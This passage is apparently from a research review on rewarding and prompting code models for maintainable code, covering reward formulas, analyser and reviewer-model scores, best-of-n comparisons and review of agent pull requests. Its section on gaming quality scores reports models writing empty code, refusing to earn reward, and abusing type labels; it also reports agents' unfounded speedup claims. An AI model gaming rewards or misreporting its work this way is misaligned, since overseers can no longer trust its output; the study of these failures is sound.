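Success on later changes comes closest to the definition of maintainability, but it is noisy. Suppose a follow-on change succeeds 53% of the time on one version of a program and 47% of the time on another, which is roughly the average difference between human and agent code in Patel and colleagues' experiment. A trainer would need more than 500 attempts on each version to tell them apart reliably. Training averages over many tasks, so it doesn't have to identify the better version in every comparison, but most of the individual rewards would reflect luck. The reward also depends on which changes are chosen. If the follow-on task were to stop doubling foreign prices, the branch version of the shipping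 program would score higher.

### Adding or multiplying

Once trainers have a quality score, they have to combine it with the test result. Let "pass" be 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let "quality" be 1 if an analyser finds nothing wrong with it and 0 otherwise. The obvious reward is pass + quality. Another is pass × (1 + quality). The table shows what GRPO, the training method described earlier, makes of each when a group contains one program of every kind:

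| Program | pass + quality | Advantage | pass × (1 + quality) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, passes | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Messy, passes | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Clean, fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Messy, fails | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

With addition, clean code that fails ties with messy code that passes. With multiplication, failing code always gets zero.

Tying the quality reward to passing the tests matters most on hard tasks. If the two scores are simply added, an empty function always gets 0 for the tests and 1 for quality, a total of 1. A real attempt with a 20% chance of passing and a 50% chance of being clean gets 0.7 on average, so the model gets more reward for writing the empty function. If the test score is instead multiplied by one plus the quality score, the empty function gets 0 and the real attempt averages 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, assuming the two chances are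 independent.

A smaller weight on quality reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With pass + 0.1 × quality, giving up earns 0.1, which beats an honest attempt only if the attempt passes less than 5% of the time. But when every program in the group fails, their rewards differ only in quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny difference in quality can push the model towards clean code that doesn't work as strongly as a large difference would.

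The same division affects multiplication when every program passes. If half the group has a quality score of 0.80 and half has 0.81, the advantages are −1 and +1, however little weight quality has. The model can therefore keep learning from tasks it already solves every time, but small errors in the quality score can also steer the training. If every program fails, multiplication makes all the rewards zero and the model learns nothing.

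Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums of reward scores are common in published work. They advise against sums that let a good secondary score offset failed tests, and recommend counting secondary scores only after the code has passed its tests. FrontierCode similarly gives zero to any solution that fails a blocker, meaning a mandatory requirement.

### Speed as a test case

Fast code isn't necessarily maintainable, but speed is a good way to find out whether a model can learn to prefer some passing programs over others. Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks, each with a baseline program to improve and a faster version by an expert. The main part of their reward for a correct program, in the method they call RLPF, is

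(baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds scores 0.75. It earns another 0.16 for beating the baseline and would earn 0.10 more for matching the expert. Every correct program gets at least 0.15 and no failing program gets more than 0.10, so speed can never make up for a wrong answer.

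On 306 new tasks, the models produced:

| Training reward | Correct programs | Faster than the baseline | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 34 | 25 | 26.5% |
| Tests only | 153 | 97 | 36.6% |
| Speed only | 116 | 97 | 16.4% |
| RLPF | 167 | 142 | 15.0% |
| RLPF without partial credit for failing code | 121 | 95 | 21.5% |

"Slow" means no faster than the baseline. Some of the test-only model's slow programs may be nearly unchanged baselines, because each prompt contains the baseline and returning it is a safe way to pass the tests.

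Rewarding speed may not explain the whole drop from 36.6% to 15.0%, because RLPF also gives failing programs partial credit for getting closer to a correct answer, and the test-only reward doesn't. Without that credit, training for speed produced 95 fast programs, about as many as the test-only reward did, and 32 fewer correct programs. The slow share fell because fewer slow programs passed, not because the model wrote more fast ones.

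Chance may explain some of these differences, since Jing and colleagues used a single random seed. When they removed only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, the number of correct programs dropped from 167 to 122, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. They say the results can't establish that each part of the reward is necessary.

Training with the speed reward took slightly more compute than training with tests alone, at 597 GPU-hours compared with 553. The preference for faster code carried over to other tasks only modestly at most. On a different benchmark, the RLPF model's programs ran 3.9% faster on average than the untrained model's and won 57.9% of the direct comparisons.

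### Analyser scores in the reward

Yao and colleagues, whose test-only experiment appeared earlier, designed their main method, REAL, to reward quality as well. It adds two scores, the share of unit tests that a program passes and a 0-or-1 result from a static analyser, and gives −1 to code that doesn't run. The table shows how often the 7B model's code both worked and satisfied the analyser:

| Training | SafeSQL (database injection) | SecCodePLT+ (17 security weaknesses) | APPS+ (type checking) |
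|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 11% | 11% |
| Reward for tests only | 4% | 29% | 12% |
| Reward for quality only | 64% | 29% | 54% |
| Reward for both | 86% | 62% | 62% |
| Imitating good solutions | 73% | 46% | 47% |

The combined reward did best on all three sets of tasks and hardly reduced the share of working programs. On APPS+, 67% of programs worked with either the combined or the test-only reward. On SecCodePLT+, 76% worked with the combined reward and 78% with the test-only reward. The drop was larger for the smallest model, with 0.5B parameters, where 59% of SecCodePLT+ programs worked with the combined reward and 73% with the test-only reward.

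REAL adds its scores instead of multiplying them, yet the model didn't learn to give up on solving the tasks. The penalty for code that doesn't run probably helped, because an empty file crashes as soon as a test calls the missing function. A clean, working program also gets the highest reward.

These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to satisfy an analyser without losing much correctness. They are weaker evidence about maintainability, because the same analyser supplied the training reward and the final score. On APPS+, for example, the branch version of the shipping program would need only a new first line to satisfy the type checker:

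```python
def shipping_cost(w: float, a: bool) -> int:
```

The tariff would still be in two places.

The shared analyser also complicates a comparison with security tests. When Yao and colleagues replaced the analyser's score in the reward with security test results, the 7B model's joint score on SecCodePLT+ was 32% instead of 62%. They used the analyser to evaluate both models, which favoured the one trained on its scores. But that model also wrote more working programs (76% compared with 63%), and the choice of analyser can't explain that difference.

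Other experiments with analyser rewards show less about quality. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) included warnings from the linter Ruff in a weighted-sum reward. The 1.5B model's pass rate on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The paper reports no scores for style or security, and no version without the linter, so the tests alone could account for the gain. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) added a security score, but the analyser Bandit found no problems in the paper's small evaluation. If the score was also the same for every program during training, the model could not have learned anything from it.

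Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues address a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in a program the same advantage. The insecure and repaired versions of `find_orders` differ only in how they build and run the query, but in penalizing the insecure version, GRPO would also lower the probability of the function's name and first line. Their method instead traces each linter warning to the tokens that caused it.

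### Reviewer models trained on preferences

An analyser can't judge whether a name is clear or a design makes sense, but a model that has seen enough examples might. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained a family of such models, usually called reward models, on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use and security, with readability and maintainability treated as a single criterion.

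Many of the pairs come from GitHub commits that changed a single file for a single purpose. If a developer tidied up a file, the new version counts as the better one. Training adjusts the reviewer's scores r so that

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of 1 point therefore means a 73% chance that A is better, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

The largest Themis model chose the better program in 87.6% of the test pairs for readability and maintainability. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing general-purpose model, did so in 75.5%. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model built for code, chose the better program in 73.7% of the pairs about correctness but only 46.4% of those about maintainability, slightly worse than guessing.

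Models that write out a grade did especially badly. One with 14B parameters identified the better program in only 25% of the maintainability pairs. Paul and colleagues blame the coarseness of written grades. A judge that gives both programs 4 out of 5 hasn't picked either, and such ties would produce no advantage in training. They found the problem was even worse for models that write their own rubrics, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid the cost of expert rubrics.

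Themis had an advantage in this comparison because about 91% of the maintainability test pairs came from the same kind of GitHub search as its training data, although from different projects and later dates. The pairs also show what developers considered an improvement at the time, not whether the next change became easier. And a reviewer trained on single-file changes has had little chance to learn about code that duplicates something elsewhere in the project.

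High accuracy on such pairs doesn't guarantee a good training reward either. The test pairs are mostly code that people wrote for their own purposes. During training, a model generates many variations, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including code that the reviewer overrates.

Reviewer models can also replace analysers. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) trained one to predict an analyser's score, partly because it could also score code fragments that the analyser could not process. However, a reviewer trained this way also learns to miss the problems that the analyser misses.

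### How models game quality scores

A model rewarded only for code quality can avoid bad code by writing none. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments with such a reward, the model produced empty programs or only comments. Their later quality-only runs had a milder form of the problem. On APPS+, 99.8% of the 0.5B model's programs passed the type checker, but the share that worked fell from 20% to 4%.

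Training on quality alone doesn't always have this effect. The 7B model's pass rate on the same tasks fell only from 59% to 56%, and Ouyang and colleagues' model, trained only on Pylint scores, solved more tasks than a version trained on test results. A model that usually writes working code may produce empty programs too rarely for training to reinforce them.

Liu and colleagues had the same problem with PurpCode. Their reward for security tasks was at first 1 for a secure answer and 0 for an insecure one, and the model learned to write no code, which always counted as secure. They then gave the full reward only for answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 for a refusal, because a model should refuse some requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

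That still leaves an incentive to refuse. If the model has a 70% chance of writing secure code, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and a refusal earns 0.8, so an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance is above 80%. PurpCode's training also included ordinary programming tasks and penalized needless refusals of basic security questions. Liu and colleagues report that such refusals became less common overall.

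Multiplying the quality score by the test result removes the reward for empty code, but a model can still game the score with code that passes. It could satisfy a type checker by labelling everything `Any`, which makes the checker accept any type. It could also lower a complexity score by splitting functions arbitrarily, as agents did in the SlopCodeBench experiments. Special-cased code would also earn the full reward if the analyser reported no problems.

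*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) trained models on pairs of secure and insecure programs using localized preference optimization (LPO), which focuses on the few tokens that determine whether the code is secure. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), reports that LPO reduced security issues by 19–40%.

To create the secure examples, a model revised code repeatedly. One example, a function that identifies a file's type, still had a vulnerability after the first revision because it pasted the file's name into a system command. After two more, it looked roughly like this:

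```python
def get_file_info(filename):
    safe_filename = shlex.quote(filename)
    try:
        result = subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", safe_filename],
                                capture_output=True, text=True, check=True)
        return result.stdout
    except Exception as e:
        return f"Error getting file info: {e}"
```

The paper calls this over-engineered and warns that such examples may make the training data less useful. The call to `subprocess.run` already passes the name separately from the command, so it doesn't need `shlex.quote`, and adding it introduces a bug. If the name is `my photo.jpg`, `shlex.quote` puts quotation marks around it, and the program looks for a file whose name includes them. The last line also returns an error message as if it were information about the file. The code could still pass a security analyser, and it would pass a test with a simple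 file name.

### Do other measures agree?

Since models can satisfy a score in so many ways, the best evidence comes from measures not used in training. Robeyns and Aitchison used one such measure, the blind comparisons described earlier, and the model trained with a quality score clearly did better, although their models were small.

Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests and analyser results, and trained two further versions of each by other methods. For a harder comparison, he let each untrained model write four programs and keep the one placed highest by an analyser-based ranking. The trained models' code still had 2.5 to 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, but cognitive complexity didn't differ clearly, and people rated the code from the combined reward only 0.07 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

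Training may also have made the larger Gemma model worse at solving some tasks. All three trained versions solved 8 to 11 percentage points fewer of the extended HumanEval tasks than a single attempt by the untrained model. They showed no clear loss on newer contest problems, so the drop may be specific to extended HumanEval.

Researchers mostly don't know how training a model for one kind of code quality affects other kinds. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured a kind of quality that the method didn't target. Jing and colleagues, for example, don't report whether RLPF's faster programs are harder to read.

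### What model developers disclose

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, discussed earlier, is a rare detailed account from a company that releases models. But the penalties it describes were meant to prevent shortcuts rather than to make code easier to maintain, and its judge for web pages ended up encouraging longer code.

Some developers filter training code for quality before reinforcement learning begins. Kadam describes how the team that built phi-1, a small model from 2023, had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 code files and used the ratings to filter code from the web. Large pretraining projects also filter for properties related to readability, but according to Kadam they report only whether the resulting models' code works, so readers can't tell whether the filtering made that code easier to read.

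## Can prompts, repeated sampling and review tools improve the code?

A team that uses a released model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the request, ask for several versions, or have somebody check the result. Kadam tested seven methods that work this way:

| Method | How it works | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | The prompt also asks for readable, fast or secure code | 1 |
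| Planning first | The model outlines the program's structure, then writes it | 1 |
| Retrieval | The prompt includes style-guide passages and examples of secure code | 1 |
| Self-revision | The model criticizes its own program and rewrites it | 1, plus 2 per round |
| Reviewer agent | A second copy of the model criticizes the program, and the first rewrites it | 1, plus 2 per round |
| Analyser loop | A static analyser checks the program, and the model fixes what it reports | 1, plus 1 per round |
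| Best-of-n | The model writes n separate programs, and an automatic ranking picks one | n |

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Suppose a model keeps the shop's tariff in one place in 30% of its programs, and a reviewer agent that uses eight calls per task raises this to 60%. Eight independent attempts without the reviewer would use the same number of calls and include at least one such program 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time. Best-of-eight therefore beats the reviewer agent if the team can recognize that program, but if the team has to pick at random, the figure stays at 30%.

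Best-of-n therefore depends on its ranking. Kadam's ranking discards programs that fail the examples in the task description, then orders the rest by a weighted count of analyser findings, lowest first. It probably wouldn't detect a tariff duplicated in different code, so the reviewer agent could still do better in this example.

A flawed ranking can also do more damage as n grows. Suppose one attempt in 20 produces a wrong program that passes the visible examples and always looks tidier than the correct ones. With one attempt, the team gets such a program 5% of the time. With 16 attempts, the ranking selects one 56% of the time. Kadam saw a milder version of this effect on both Gemma 4 models, where best-of-n solved fewer of the extended HumanEval tasks as n increased.

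Few studies compare self-repair with resampling using equal compute. Olausson and colleagues did, and found that letting a model repair its own code was often only modestly better than generating the same number of new programs, and sometimes no better. They measured only correctness. Kadam extended the comparison to maintainability, speed and security.

### What four calls buy

The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and the two Gemma 4 models, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task. Kadam ran every combination three times. Methods that need only one call spent the rest of their budget on extra attempts, with the same ranking as best-of-n. These are the results at four calls, averaged over the four models:

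| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) | Works and is secure (BaxBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 26.5 | 9.5 | 3.89 | 37.0% |
| Quality instruction | 25.1 | 9.2 | 4.02 | 38.3% |
| Planning first | 23.6 | 8.8 | 4.17 | 37.2% |
| Retrieval | 20.6 | 8.7 | 4.23 | 42.1% |
| Self-revision | 24.1 | 9.0 | 4.13 | 39.2% |
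| Reviewer agent | 22.7 | 8.6 | 4.25 | 39.5% |
| Analyser loop | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.02 | 41.7% |
| Best of four | 19.3 | 9.1 | 4.35 | 42.9% |

Every method beats the single attempt in every column, but most of the gains disappear when the methods are compared with best-of-four. Self-revision, for example, yields about two fewer issues per thousand lines than the single attempt, while choosing the best of four separate programs yields about seven fewer.

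The issue count favours best-of-four because best-of-four ranks its samples with some of the same analysers. Kadam therefore gives more weight to four measures that the ranking doesn't use: complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks. Across these measures and four models, best-of-four matched or beat each of the other methods in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons.

"Matched" only means that the difference was within the margin of error. Planning and the reviewer agent were clearly better than best-of-four on complexity for two of the four models, and clearly worse for none. The methods that revise code could also stop early, and on average used about 60% of their allowed calls. Best-of-n is a strong and simple default, but the experiment doesn't show that the alternatives are useless.

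The tasks were also short. On DeepSWE, where one "call" is an entire agent run on a real codebase, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% of the tasks in a single run and 66–68% with planning, retrieval, self-revision or the analyser loop. These losses are only slightly larger than the margin of error, and the other three models showed no clear change. DeepSWE measures only whether the code works, so it can't show whether any of the methods made agents' code easier to maintain.

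### Why did asking for quality backfire?

With one call and no ranking, the quality instruction increased maintainability issues by 4 to 7 per thousand lines on all four models. The programs were also 9 to 14% longer, so the number of issues per program rose too. Complexity barely changed. One judge gave slightly higher scores in a few cases, but a second judge didn't confirm the difference.

This result shows only the effect of adding a general request for quality to a specific one, because the prompts in the maintainability tests already asked for a particular quality, such as clear names or a certain number of modules. In SlopCodeBench, where the original prompt asked only for working code, adding a list of faults to avoid greatly reduced erosion. Kadam also cites an experiment in which telling the model to act as a developer who follows good maintainability practices led to fewer code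 smells and lower complexity, but slightly less correct code.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of 24 studies, concludes that prompt design, task specification and human oversight are critical to quality. But it summarizes published results without rerunning the methods at equal cost. The evidence suggests that naming specific faults can help when the prompt would otherwise not mention quality, and that asking for good code in general terms adds little.

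Repeatedly asking a model to improve its code can make it worse. Kadam cites a test in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten initially secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

### What the analyser loop improves

In each round of the analyser loop, the model receives up to three findings, security problems first. The loop keeps the new version only if it has fewer findings and still passes the visible tests. Compared with a single attempt, the loop reduced maintainability issues per thousand lines by 61–64% for every model.

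A judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-four's on all four models, but preferred it to code from a single attempt on three of them. Human raters scored the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four's, which is within the margin of error of 0.26.

The share of programs with a security warning was also 17 to 22 percentage points lower with the loop than with best-of-four, but there was no clear difference between the two methods on the two benchmarks that test or attack the programs. In a separate user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed checks by the analyser CodeQL.

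The loop also lowered the share of extended HumanEval tasks that three models solved, by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with a single attempt. The visible tests can't prevent this if they cover too little. When Pylint flags too many `return` statements in the shipping program, a model might merge some branches and get the price of a heavy foreign parcel wrong, and visible tests that include only light parcels would still pass. However, none of the methods showed a clear loss on newer contest problems, so the drop may again be specific to HumanEval.

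### One win in 66

Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Some were highly cited, and others came from recent papers that claimed especially large gains. Compared with a single attempt, 51 improved what they were designed to improve. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, one was better and 22 were worse by more than the margin of error, and the other 43 were within it.

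Of the 66 techniques, only CodeChain, which has a model revise its programs around reusable parts, beat best-of-n. If all 66 were equal to best-of-n, chance alone would produce one or two such wins (2.5% of 66 is 1.65), so this isn't good evidence that CodeChain is better.

But the test put maintainability techniques at a particular disadvantage because it scored them by Pylint, and best-of-n uses Pylint findings to choose its program. A technique that improved the design without reducing the number of Pylint findings would have looked like a failure. Techniques that use only one or two calls were also at a disadvantage because they were compared with the same four-call reference as the others. When Kadam matched the budgets more closely, the number of techniques with better average scores than best-of-n rose only from 16 to 19, so the unequal budgets explain little of the result.

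All of these results come from a preprint with a single author, whose employer, Cerby, paid for the work. Language models helped draft the text, and Claude Opus 5.5 screened the literature, extracted the data, judged the code, and was one of the models tested. Kadam discloses this and added a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave similar results. The other human raters were his colleagues, though they didn't know which method had produced each program. The pattern is credible because it appears across different models and measures and agrees with earlier work on correctness, but the exact numbers need independent confirmation.

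### Who reviews agents' code?

Many agent pull requests receive little visible review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests in popular repositories. Only about 18% of all these comments came from people directly reviewing the work, and another 8% came from people giving an agent instructions. Maintainers may also read code without commenting, so these figures don't show how much code went unchecked.

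AI reviewers have less influence on the code than human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. About 85–87% of the conversations AI reviewers started ended with their first comment. Human reviewers also asked about the purpose of a change and explained the project's conventions, which AI reviewers seldom did.

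A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI suggestions were wrong, since AI reviewers made more suggestions than human reviewers did, and busy developers may ignore a bot more readily than a colleague. When developers did adopt AI suggestions, the code grew more in size and complexity than after human suggestions. The added code could be needless elaboration or an error check that had been missing, and measures of size and complexity can't distinguish the two. The data end in November 2025, so newer reviewers may do better.

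Human reviewers also approve code that later needs fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests. Information available at the time of the merge, excluding the code itself, barely distinguished the pull requests that later needed fixing from the rest.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Maintainers' decisions to merge had no detectable connection with the accompanying tests or measurements, and depended more on the agent's record in that project. When the researchers reran 30 of the merged changes, nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Most of the rejected claims they reran didn't hold up either, so the maintainers' decisions weren't arbitrary, but running the code would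 have caught mistakes the maintainers missed.

Some teams therefore add an automatic merge gate. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) describes an organization that uses SonarQube to reject any change with more than one "blocker" bug or vulnerability, or more than two "critical" ones. The developers liked the clear reports, but the paper gives no measurements of how the gate affected the code. A gate like this would accept the branch version of the shipping program, because a duplicated tariff is neither a bug nor a vulnerability. An agent that keeps revising its code until it passes the gate is in effect running an analyser loop, with the same risk that the revisions satisfy the analyser but achieve little else.

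### Revising after a reviewer's comments

METR gave its agents only one attempt, so its merge rates don't show how many rejected patches an agent could fix using the maintainer's comments. Observational studies partly answer this. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 agent pull requests closely and found that more rounds of revision alone made little difference to whether they were merged. Merged pull requests tended to have comments that the agent could act on and revisions that moved towards what the reviewer wanted. Incomplete solutions and changes that conflicted with a project's policies consistently failed to merge. *AIDev* (2026), which describes a widely used dataset of agents' pull requests, notes that not every coding agent supports review comments, so some agents couldn't respond to them at all.

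*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an attempt to turn reviewers' comments into code changes automatically, which succeeded for up to 31% of comments. At that rate, an agent would fix a patch with one complaint about a third of the time, but it would fix all the problems in a patch with three unrelated complaints only about 3% of the time. Current agents may do much better, but success on single comments still overstates how many patches become mergeable.

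Automatic fixes can also slow reviewers down. In a randomized trial at one company, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at changes when they saw AI-written patches for their comments. The slowdown disappeared in a second trial, which showed the patches to the code's author but kept them collapsed for the reviewer. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports shorter reviews in a company's trial of its own review assistant with over 200 engineers, but neither result shows that the code got better.

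Evidence from public repositories is hard to combine. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that many studies use the same dataset, AIDev, but reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they include. A controlled test would repeat METR's review and return each rejected patch to the agent with the maintainer's comments. It would also need a comparison group in which the agent starts again without comments, because a second attempt might succeed more often even without feedback.
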